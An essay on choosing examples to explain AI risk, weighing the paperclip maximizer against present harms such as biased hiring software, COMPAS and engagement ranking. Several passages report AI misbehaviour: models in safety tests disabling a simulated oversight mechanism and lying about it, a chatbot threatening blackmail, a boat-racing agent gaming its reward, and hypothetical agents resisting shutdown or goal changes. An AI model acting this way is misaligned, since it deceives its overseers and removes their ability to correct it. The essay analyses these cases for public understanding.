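# Outlandish and Everyday Examples in Explaining AI Risk: Which Ones Persuade Whom

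## Kinds of example and what they are meant to achieve

People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) usually explain the danger through examples. One speaker describes a machine that turns the planet into paperclips, another describes a chatbot that grieving parents hold responsible for their son's suicide, and a third describes a program that rejects Black job applicants more often than white ones. Researchers, campaigners and politicians disagree about which examples to use. Part of the disagreement is about the risk itself. Much of the rest arises because speakers want different things from their listeners and treat "outlandish" and "everyday" as if they were two ends of a single scale.

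The paperclip story comes from philosophy. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds at nearly everything. Its well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing its goals, and its only goal becomes making paperclips. It resists any attempt to change that goal and converts first the Earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom described the short paper as "a cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas". To take the story as a warning about the real world, a listener with no technical background has to accept that such a machine could exist, that it could be brilliant and still have no goal except making paperclips, and that nobody could stop it. She also has to see that the paperclips stand for any badly chosen goal. She can't check any of this against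 her own experience.

The other explanation is about hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4.2 million job applications that passed through one vendor's screening software between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model rated each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend" based on their play. The researchers applied a standard test from US employment law, which flags a job when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most selected group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. About 26% of the applications from Black applicants went to positions that failed the test. If recommendation rates had been equal, 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian candidates would have advanced, according to the researchers' plain-language summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias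 and Systemic Rejection* (2026).

The listener has to accept much less in the hiring example, since she knows what a job application is and what a rejection feels like. She still has to trust a method, because the same data pass the four-fifths test when all the jobs are pooled. The disparity appears only when each job is examined separately, and it appears despite the vendor's attempt to remove bias from its models. Even if she accepts all of this, none of it bears directly on human extinction.

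### The range of examples

Those two cases are near the ends of a wide range. The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment, with most of the detail removed to make one point clear, and is not meant as a forecast. Takeover fiction, such as *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or *Ex Machina*, is about as far from daily life but adds characters and a plot. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that these films give audiences a familiar way to picture a loss of control, but complain that they also make AI takeover seem like a matter for superhero villains.

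Some examples are forecasts written as stories, with dates, so events can prove them wrong. The best-known is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-writers published in April 2025. It describes the following years in order, from slightly better office software to machines that no government can restrain.

In a laboratory demonstration, researchers set up a situation and record what an actual AI model does in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes tests in which researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. The behaviour in such a test is real, but a sceptic can object that the setting is staged.

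Real incidents happen outside the laboratory, to people who did not agree to take part in a test. The same report cites an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Present-day harms, the last kind, are patterns that continue over time: biased screening, lost jobs, children who grow attached to chatbots. Incidents and harms are not sharply separated. The suicide of the teenager Adam Raine, whose parents sued OpenAI, is a single event that campaigners use to represent a pattern. Speakers who cite court cases also have to check what the court decided. *Mobley v. Workday* is a lawsuit that accuses a software company's applicant screening of discrimination by race, age and disability. The June 2026 decision dealt with a motion to dismiss and was not a final ruling on the merits, as the law firm Duane Morris points out.

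### Strangeness, size and nearness

An outlandish example is usually one whose events are far from anything the audience has seen, and an everyday example draws on harm that AI systems already do. These labels are not opposites, because "outlandish" describes how strange the events are, while "everyday" mostly describes when they happen. People also tend to hear both words as judgements about how much harm is at stake, but strangeness, amount of harm and nearness in time can vary separately. The hiring study describes familiar, limited harm that is happening now, so it differs in all three ways from the paperclip story, whose harm is strange, enormous and undated. If a listener finds one of them more convincing, we can't tell from that comparison which difference is the reason.

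An example can be strange but minor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes among its examples of deceptive output a game-playing AI that failed to answer another player, then gave the excuse that it was "on the phone" with its girlfriend. Few people have seen a machine make an excuse like this, and the damage was a delay in a game.

Nuclear war is the reverse, familiar and catastrophic. The 1983 television film *The Day After* showed Americans a nuclear attack on their own country, and Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that shifted opinion and policy. They generally hold that people turn away from talk of mass death, but they explain this exception by saying that viewers in 1983 had seen the pictures of Hiroshima at school and that many millions had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after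 the fact. If it is right, how strange an example seems depends on the audience as much as on the story, and can change with people's experience. The nearest AI equivalent is a system that helps somebody build a nuclear or biological weapon, since the AI's help is the only unfamiliar part.

A rough placement of five examples shows how little the three properties move together:

| Example | Strangeness | Size of harm | Nearness |
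|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer | Very strange | Human extinction | No date |
| *AI 2027* | Ordinary at the start, very strange by the end | Extinction in one of two endings | Within about five years of publication |
| Weapon of mass destruction built with AI help | Mostly familiar | Up to millions of deaths | Uncertain |
| Game-playing AI's excuse | Strange | Almost none | Has happened |
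| Biased hiring software | Familiar | Lost chances for many applicants | Has happened |

Examples at the largest scale often refer to existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom's fuller definition, in *Existential Risk*, covers any intelligent life that began on Earth, which might die out too early or survive but permanently lose most of its potential. The term is narrower than catastrophe. Bostrom's earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons because humanity could eventually recover. The term is also wider than extinction, since it includes a world in which everybody survives but something essential to human life is permanently lost.

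Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. The term does not specify how bad the result is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research aims, includes both systems that actively undermine control and people who passively cede it. The passive version can look ordinary. For example, offices and ministries hand over one decision after another because the software does the work well, until nobody can take the decisions back.

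Definitions of loss of control differ enough to cause trouble for a speaker. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared several in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, written for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. One US Senate bill includes any scenario in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which may be broad enough to cover the threatening chatbot. Stix and colleagues prefer to grade cases by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop). A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as extinction would be. They worry that without such grades people will raise undue alarm over minor events, and audiences will then dismiss the whole subject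 as speculation.

### What a speaker may want from an example

Whether an example "works" depends on what it was for. A speaker may be after any of these results:

- Attention. The listener stops, reads on, or tells somebody else.
- Understanding. The listener can explain afterwards how the harm would come about. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, treats this as a practical necessity: a politician who cannot repeat an argument will be reluctant to speak on it.
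- A higher estimate of the risk. The listener now thinks the harm more probable than before.
- Worry. The listener feels concerned, which can happen without any change in the estimate. A parent may think a harm rare and dread it all the same.
- Priority over other issues, which researchers call salience. In the polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, about 60% of people say they are concerned about loss of control, and yet AI ranks below war, climate change and unemployment when people put problems in order.
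- Trust in the speaker. The listener comes away thinking this person honest and competent, and will hear the next argument.
- Action, such as signing a petition, writing to a representative, or endorsing a policy in public.

An example can achieve one of these aims without achieving another. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has its worst case as its title. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), written while he was collecting endorsements for the book, Soares reports that some members of Congress had praised it in private but that none of them was yet willing to endorse it in public. The book had won their attention and possibly their agreement, but it had not led them to act. Their praise may also have been only polite. García Martínez, who briefed British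 parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI, found them too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, and so counts introductions, sponsored events and public signatures instead of compliments.

Familiar examples can also fail to make people see AI risk as a political issue. Trippenbach and colleagues found that focus group participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to those jobs with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

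### Known harms first, or the worst case first

Trippenbach and colleagues make the main case for beginning with familiar harms. They accept that AI could cause extinction and want policy to prevent it, but they doubt that an ordinary listener can do much with that message. Reminders of death make people defensive. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a story like *AI 2027*, in which progress keeps speeding up, feels unrealistic to them. And listeners engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives, whereas any parent can picture a child confiding in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore propose to mobilise people around jobs and children, make AI a higher political priority, and use that pressure to obtain rules that reduce the larger risks too. Much of the psychology they cite comes from research on other subjects, such as advertising and cancer care, so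 on its own it is better at explaining why extinction talk might fail than at showing that it does. Their own message test, in which existential risk came last of six themes, is more direct evidence.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post by a technology founder, adds the precedent of Molly Russell, whose father spoke publicly after her death about the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had pushed to her. The law that followed, Britain's Online Safety Act, covers far more than the harm that started the campaign. The founder openly bets that AI could go the same way, and that a parent who first pays attention because of companion chatbots may come to understand why developers cannot make these systems reliably safe in other uses.

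Soares, by contrast, thinks people who believe AI may kill everyone should say so plainly and often, though without arrogance. His first reason is that listeners notice embarrassment, and a speaker who treats the belief as shameful teaches them to do the same. He describes a dinner where he had urged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians produce nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that he feared superintelligence could start to wipe out humanity within as little as three years. Soares's second reason is that people distrust a speaker who believes in an extinction threat but asks only for annual reports. The mismatch "smells fishy", in the words of MIRI's essay, and the audience looks for a hidden motive.

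His evidence comes mostly from people he met or approached for endorsements. Five of about seven national security professionals praised the book strongly, which surprised him, but most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. This is some evidence that blunt talk can work with well-placed individuals, but little evidence of how it would work with a voter who has only ten minutes to spare.

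The two sides are, to a fair extent, talking about different audiences and different results. The founder who wants extinction kept out of the first sentence grants that ControlAI won over more than a hundred parliamentarians by mentioning it. The two kinds of message also don't seem to compete for a fixed amount of concern. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that present harms worry people more and that headlines about catastrophe do not reduce that worry.

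The main disagreement is about what happens after a familiar harm has drawn someone in. Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern about jobs or children to carry over into support for rules to prevent catastrophe. Soares expects watered-down talk to keep attention on the wrong problems. The question does not arise for a speaker whose subject is discrimination, because the familiar harm is itself the concern. Bommasani and colleagues use the hiring study to argue for more transparency in hiring algorithms and more access for independent researchers.

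SB 1047 was a California bill that, as Soares describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder one might have survived. Soares pointed to national politicians who attacked AI regulation as a gift to China or to the big technology firms, and concluded that they had never understood the bill as being about extinction. He concedes that the episode is consistent with both interpretations.

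## What the paperclip maximizer shows and what present-day harms show

Speakers make an inference when they move from a biased hiring program to humanity losing control of its machines, or from paperclips to the systems that companies are building now. Experiments can test whether audiences accept the inference, but whether they should accept it depends on which claim the example supports. People tell the paperclip maximizer story in several versions, which don't all support the same claim.

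### The versions of the story

The paperclip machine appears twice in the 2003 paper. Bostrom first uses it to illustrate that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives, one of the ways he lists in which superintelligence would differ from other technology. Just before that, he describes a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity and which has no wish to rebel, and he regards both machines as possible. The paperclip machine returns when he discusses how development could go wrong. The creators might build a superintelligence that serves only themselves, a programming mistake might produce the paperclip machine, or the result might be a "false utopia" that only looks desirable. The paper never describes anyone asking for paperclips. Bostrom concluded that the overall risk would probably be smallest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible",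 since it could then help against other dangers such as war with advanced nanotechnology.

Who first thought of the example is uncertain. In March 2003 Yudkowsky wrote to a mailing list about hostile AIs with "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". In the revision history of *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on an AI safety wiki, one version credits Bostrom and another credits conversations between him and Yudkowsky.

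A natural response to the 2003 story is to give the machine a modest goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, answered this in a footnote about an AI that only has "to make 32 paperclips". After making and counting them, the AI is 99.9% certain that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. A second count would raise this to 99.99%. If the machine ranks its options purely by the probability of having succeeded, and loses nothing it values by counting again, it will always choose another count over stopping. Each count adds less certainty than the one before but always adds some, so the machine keeps acquiring resources for further tests. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, retells a variant in which the task is to make a million paperclips and then safely shut down. Because the machine could have miscounted, or gamma rays could have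 caused hardware faults, it has an incentive to turn the planet into counting equipment.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* sets the example in a factory, which the 2003 paper does not. The AI manages production and is given the goal of making as many paperclips as possible.

Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant something else. According to the wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the people in his version gave the AI some other goal, and the AI's internal processes settled on one that looks completely arbitrary to a human. The "paperclips" were tiny molecular shapes, or "squiggles", that happened to look like paperclips. They were tiny because, if every object scores one point, the AI scores most by making each object as small as it can be and still count. But Yudkowsky does not think the argument depends on size, and giant mechanical clocks would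 work as well. The argument does require that the objects be worthless even to somebody with very broad ideas about what has value.

### A command obeyed too literally

Many people know the paperclip maximizer as a story about a careless order. In *AGI could end humanity in more subtle ways*, an article on the news site The Decoder, somebody tells a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible, and the system takes the order literally. The moral seems to be that we should word our commands carefully, as with the genie in the lamp.

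Researchers call this an outer alignment failure, meaning that people gave the AI the wrong goal. Yudkowsky meant to illustrate inner alignment failure, in which people aim at one goal and the AI ends up with another. More careful wording would help with the genie, but not with an inner alignment failure, because the AI never took on the goal that people intended.

Readers who have only heard the genie version can easily reply that a chatbot already understands what they mean. A participant in a 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's book made a similar objection under the post *Superintelligence 12*. He argued that if a machine can understand "make ten paperclips", it can also understand an instruction to stop afterwards and leave the world as it was. The post summarises Bostrom's reply to such arguments with a different example, in which an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses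 their facial muscles into a grin. The AI understands that its programmers wanted happiness, but its goal is to produce smiles, not to do what they had in mind.

This reply works only if a system can understand what we want and still have different goals. The genie version hides that condition because it presents the problem as a failure of understanding. Still, the misreading describes a real kind of error, since programs do pursue badly chosen targets to the letter, as the boat-racing case below illustrates. This danger differs from the one Yudkowsky had in mind, and a speaker who tells the factory version is using one that Bostrom himself published.

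### The argument, premise by premise

Behind all these versions is an argument with four premises:

- High capability: an AI system comes to outperform people by a wide margin at planning, science and persuasion.
- The orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal.
- Instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and staying switched on.
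- No effective correction: people cannot change the system's goal or switch it off in time.

The paperclip story assumes high capability without arguing for it. Bostrom gives reasons elsewhere in the 2003 paper, among them that software is easy to copy and that a machine could improve its own code, so the step from roughly human ability to superintelligence might take days. But someone who has heard only the story won't know these reasons. The economist Caplan (2016) disputed rapid gains in capability when he answered a list of premises that Yudkowsky had drawn up. He agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and accepted instrumental convergence, but he thought rapid gains implausible, adding that he would be grateful for self-driving cars before his younger son was old enough to drive in ten years' time. That comparison is weaker now that driverless taxis carry passengers in several American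 cities. His objection that Yudkowsky had claimed only a "possibility", with no probability and no date, has held up better. Yudkowsky conceded that only probabilities matter, but said that nobody has good knowledge of the timing.

The paperclip story is most vivid as an illustration of the orthogonality thesis, but it is not an argument for the thesis. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and he sees no reason why that skill could not serve any goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may have no room for very complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. A more detailed picture of the paperclip machine will not persuade a listener who finds it incoherent. She needs an argument such as the one in Armstrong's *General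 Purpose Intelligence*, which defends a somewhat narrower thesis by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe, first as impractical theoretical constructions and then as physically possible machines.

Even if the thesis is entirely true, it establishes only what could exist, not what will. Bostrom says in a footnote that it doesn't imply any particular goal would be easy to install. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that a real system would end up with a harmful goal. The 2003 story supplies this premise by stipulating a programming mistake. Caplan also noticed the gap. He wrote that "not automatically nice" is a flimsy reason to worry, since humans are not automatically nice either, and proposed replacing it with the claim that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice.

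The paperclip maximizer story gives reasons to expect instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky's entry on it defines the maximizer as an agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips, counting each paperclip for as many seconds as it lasts. Such an agent has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can make more paperclips if it is still running next year. It also has reasons to acquire more metal, energy and better technology, and greater intelligence would help with all of these aims. If its programmers changed its goal to making staples, there would be fewer paperclips, so the change is a loss by its present goal. The machine doesn't need to hate people to have reasons to harm them, since they might interfere with its plan and are made of atoms it could use.

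Bostrom's 2012 paper sets out these five means (survival, an unchanged goal, better thinking, better technology and more resources) for a wide range of final goals. He also describes limits that people usually leave out when they retell the story. An agent may use more resources expanding than it gains if its technology is inefficient or if it faces rivals of equal power. Sometimes an agent has a reason to change its own goal, for instance to win the trust of partners who can inspect it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises a more basic difficulty. Such arguments depend on an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and he doubts that the accounts philosophers have worked out can support the frightening conclusion.

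In 2003 Bostrom used the claim about unchanged goals to reassure readers. He reasoned that a superintelligence that starts out friendly can be relied on to stay friendly, just as a true friend doesn't want to become somebody who would hurt you. By the same reasoning, nobody could persuade the paperclip machine to change its goal, so the outcome depends on getting the first goal right.

The paperclip story gives the machine a motive to resist correction, which follows from instrumental convergence, but it gives no independent reason to think that the resistance would succeed. For that, the story has to assume that the machine is more capable than everyone else. A paperclip maximizer with a toddler's abilities would have the same motive, but somebody would unplug it. According to a summary of Bostrom's book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a superintelligence with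 a decisive advantage over all other intelligences could turn even a minor error in its goals into a disaster.

The obvious remedy is an off switch that the machine will let people use, but Burden describes why this is hard to arrange. Soares and colleagues studied how much value an agent with a shutdown button should place on being shut down. If the value is too low, the agent will resist. If it is too high, the agent will try to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving so badly that its overseers have no choice. An agent made exactly indifferent has an incentive to gamble, and to force a shutdown whenever the gamble turns out badly. The result applies to agents that maximize a fixed measure of value, and it is disputed whether real systems will be like that.

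### Three objections

The oldest objection is that a superintelligence would see how silly its goal is. On a mailing list in February 2004, Keith Henson suggested that the machine might think about what paperclips are for, switch to report covers because they do the job better, and then reconsider whether papers need fastening at all. Yudkowsky (2004) replied by asking why any of that would matter to a mind that only wants paperclips. Better ways of holding paper together are improvements only by our standards, and the machine would see them as a waste of material it could turn into paperclips.

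A stronger, philosophical form of the objection is that there may be moral facts, and that anyone who fully understands them may be moved to act on them. Bostrom answers with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own pain unless it will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit, a philosopher, thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but argues that the man might still plan brilliantly, and that brilliant planning is what would make a machine dangerous. His answer shows only that it is possible for a machine to be clever without being wise.

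*Superintelligence 12* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who accuses the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines and asks why an intelligent robot would want to depose its masters. He adds that being smart is not the same as wanting something, which comes close to conceding the orthogonality thesis. He rejects the idea that machines would seek power, but he treats power-seeking as a matter of temperament. His objection therefore applies to robots that lust for power, but not to the paperclip maximizer, which acquires resources because they are useful for making paperclips.

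Another common objection is that nobody would build such a thing, and those who use the example agree. According to the wiki entry, paperclips suited the purpose because such a machine is very unlikely and the goal carries no emotional charge, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Caplan worried about governments that build hostile AIs on purpose, and one of his readers replied that he had forgotten bugs, which every large program has. But most bugs make a program work badly, while the argument depends on a system that works superbly towards the wrong end. *Superintelligence 12* illustrates the difference with a satnav, which guides you competently to the wrong place if you type in the wrong address but doesn't work if you connect its wires wrongly. Only errors like the wrong address lead to paperclips, and the story gives no reason to expect them.

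The best-supported objection to the paperclip maximizer is that the AI companies have built doesn't resemble it. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, Salib and Goldstein (2025) point out that the classic argument treats an AI's goals as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. But language models learn by imitating human text, and their goals in conversation look vaguely human. They have also become excellent at reasoning without becoming maximizers of anything. Salib and Goldstein find it hard to imagine a chatbot using up the world to keep recounting its paperclips.

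They think AI could still be dangerous. Developers now put language models through a second phase of training that rewards correct answers to hard problems, whatever reasoning produces them. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, which mastered board games with strategies people found alien, and it may make the models' goals less humanlike. Humanlike systems could also be dangerous, since humans fight over scarce resources.

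Burden adds that people are not obviously maximizers either, so general intelligence doesn't require maximizing. This badly weakens the 32-paperclip version, which depends on a machine that never stops at a good enough result. It weakens the milder form of instrumental convergence less, because people who maximize nothing still want money and prefer to stay alive, and an AI with a long task to finish would have some reason to avoid being switched off halfway.

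### What present-day harms show

The paperclip story is strongest at explaining why a machine with a bad goal would be dangerous and weakest at explaining why a real machine would have one. Everyday examples have roughly the opposite strengths.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky themselves begin *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* with near-future issues and only later turn to machines more intelligent than people. Their opening example is an everyday one, an imaginary bank whose software recommends mortgage applications for approval. The software cannot see an applicant's race, yet it turns down Black applicants who are as well qualified as the white applicants it accepts, perhaps because it has picked up on addresses. They conclude that people should be able to inspect a program that makes such decisions, which follows much more directly from the example than a claim that software will escape human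 control would.

One real case is COMPAS, a program that courts in several US states have used in sentencing to score how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated about 45% of the Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of the white defendants. The company that made COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants.

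Both sides could be right, as a hypothetical example shows. Take two groups of 1,000 people, and suppose 500 reoffend in one and 300 in the other. In each group, the program flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40% of the 500 who do not reoffend. In the second it flags 300, 120 of them wrongly, which is 17% of the 700 who do not reoffend. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first. Chouldechova and, separately, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that an imperfect predictor cannot satisfy both ideas of fairness when the underlying rates differ.

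A speaker can infer from the COMPAS dispute, when discussing larger risks, that people want things no single measure captures and that a powerful system would act on whichever measure they chose. The inference fails in two respects. COMPAS has no plans and does not act on the world, so it cannot resist a judge who ignores it or a legislature that bans it. The conflict between fairness measures also shrinks as prediction improves and disappears for a perfect predictor, whereas the paperclip argument requires that greater capability make matters worse.

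Bias is not always easy to correct, though. In the hiring study, the disparity persisted after the vendor tried to remove it, and it did not show up in the pooled figures. Correction can fail because nobody looked in the right place, which is a useful warning about oversight in general. But a disparity that people overlook is quite different from a machine that hides things on purpose.

Recommendation systems come closer to the paperclip maximizer because they are built to maximize a target. A company running a social network wants to show people what they value but can't measure that, so it rewards the system for clicks, comments or time spent. Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system which learns to maximize clicks can succeed either by finding what a user likes or by gradually changing the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. This can happen without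 anyone intending it. It is hard to establish how much users have changed this way, because they also change for other reasons and choose much of what they see.

Facebook's ranking formula is a better-documented case. Merrill and Oremus reported in *The Washington Post* in 2021 that the formula had counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes starting in 2017. By 2019 the company's data scientists had confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to zero in 2020, and users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content.

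This case supports the claim that a measurable stand-in for what people want can cause large-scale harm. The fix was to change one number, and the software did nothing to prevent that, but the change took about three years because people inside the company disagreed about whether to make it. An audience that hears this story learns that human interests can delay a correction, which fits the passive kind of loss of control, but not that an AI would defend its own goal.

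The boat-racing program is the neatest of these examples, and it harmed nobody. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described it in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained an agent by trial and error to play CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats around a course. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers used the score as the reward, assuming that an agent that scored well would also finish the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored about 20% more on average than human players.

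In the boat example, an actual program pursued its stated goal very well and defeated the purpose of that goal. A speaker can reasonably argue from this that a stronger system would find more such loopholes, including some that its designers cannot imagine. But the example also shows the usual remedy. The researchers watched the boat, saw what was wrong and could change the reward. The argument for catastrophe also requires that the system act where mistakes are irreversible or conceal what it is doing, and the boat example is not evidence of either.

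The boat example also shows a system faithfully pursuing the wrong goal, so it supports the genie reading rather than the lesson Yudkowsky intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2022) provides a less famous example that fits his lesson. It describes an agent trained on a simple platform game, where the reward came from reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past the coin to the end. The reward was correct, but the agent had learned something else that coincided with it during training. The scale is tiny, and "goal" may be a generous word for what the agent had, but the experiment shows the squiggle story's central claim in a form that anyone can watch.

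None of these examples supports the premise of high capability, so a speaker needs evidence about progress in AI to support it. Evidence that a real system might resist correction has to come from laboratory tests and incidents, such as the tests in which models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism. The table shows what each example can contribute.

| Example | Premise it supports | Where the inference to catastrophe breaks |
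|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer (2003) | Instrumental convergence; it pictures orthogonality without proving it | Assumes the capability, the bad goal and the failure of correction |
| 32 paperclips | Instrumental convergence, even for a modest goal | Needs a machine that never settles for good enough |
| Molecular squiggles | Orthogonality, with a goal that nobody intended | Does not show that training would produce such a goal |
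| Biased hiring or sentencing software | A harmful goal in practice, but only weakly: the chosen measure misses what people want | No plans and no resistance; better prediction can reduce the conflict |
| Engagement-based recommendation | A harmful goal in practice; slow correction | The delay came from people, not from the software |
| Boat-racing program | A harmful goal in practice, through a badly chosen reward | Researchers could see the fault and change the reward |
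| Coin-seeking agent | A harmful goal in practice, despite a correct reward | Tiny scale, no resistance and no harm |

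## How well-known AI risk illustrations were received

There is plenty of evidence that people noticed the best-known illustrations of AI risk, including sales, page views, jokes and newspaper columns. The evidence that these illustrations persuaded anyone is mostly anecdotal. Persuasion is harder to establish because it requires showing that an illustration changed someone's opinion or behavior.

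### Paperclips after *Superintelligence*

The paperclip story had a small following before Bostrom's 2014 book. The list of forum posts under the wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* gives a rough picture of how it spread. In 2011 somebody noted that the novelist who wrote *Robopocalypse*, about a robot uprising, had cited the story. Later posts link to a Guardian article in August 2014 and a piece in The Economist in June 2016, describe a Halloween costume in October 2017, and link to a New Yorker essay in March 2019.

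The book drew press coverage and praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Burden thinks this publicity may have contributed to the growth in AI safety research and funding that followed. This is about the best evidence that the paperclip story persuaded people, but it is weak, because Burden gives equal credit to the rapid progress in neural networks after 2012 and the book contains much more than the paperclip story.

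In October 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game in which the player is the AI. She clicks a button to make one paperclip, sells it, and buys machines that make more. She wins her owners' trust with gifts such as a cure for cancer, then takes over, uses up the Earth and sends probes into space until no matter is left. The player seeks power without being told to, because it makes the counter go up faster, so she acts out instrumental convergence instead of hearing it explained. Like the original story, though, the game supplies the AI's goal without explaining where it comes from.

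Steven Pinker attacked the story in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He thought it was self-defeating because it requires engineers brilliant enough to build an almost all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. The machine must also be able to work out how to rearrange matter but not what people meant by a request. Pinker considers understanding a speaker's intention part of intelligence. That argument is a good reply to the version about a careless order, but not to Yudkowsky's. His point about testing is a prediction about how companies behave.

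Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, objected on different grounds. In a 2019 *Scientific American* article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans want to dominate because they evolved that way, and that machines won't want to unless somebody builds in that drive. Stuart Russell replied in a public Facebook discussion with a more everyday example, in which a robot sent to fetch coffee resists being switched off because that would stop it from getting the coffee. LeCun responded that people would have to be extraordinarily stupid to give a powerful machine such an open-ended goal without safeguards. By then he was mostly disputing whether anyone would build such a machine rather than how it would behave.

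The people who used the example also became unhappy with it. Readers kept taking it as a warning about badly worded commands, and the wiki's editors renamed the entry. The new name has not caught on. Salib and Goldstein still used "Paperclip Maximizers" in a 2025 title, presumably because readers would recognise it.

### Robots with guns

Newspapers that reported warnings about AI in the mid-2010s often illustrated them with the red-eyed metal skeleton from *The Terminator*. In a 2016 list of myths about AI, the physicist Max Tegmark complained that such articles summarise the scenario AI researchers do not worry about. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology. The picture suggests that a machine becomes dangerous by turning conscious and evil, and that it needs a body and a gun. Tegmark worried instead about a very competent system with the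 wrong goals, which would need only an internet connection to be dangerous.

Sceptics also disliked the picture. LeCun and Zador called their article *Don't Fear the Terminator* and used the film to represent everything they thought was wrong with the warnings. The image made worried researchers look silly and made their views easier for opponents to attack. It also drew attention to the articles it illustrated, which is probably why editors kept choosing it.

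A year after Tegmark's complaint, his institute worked with Russell to make a frightening film of its own. *Slaughterbots*, which lasts about seven minutes, was released in November 2017 and shown at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. In it, an executive on a stage demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. In the invented news reports that follow, swarms of the drones kill politicians and students. At the end, Russell appears as himself and tells viewers that the film combines technologies that already exist.

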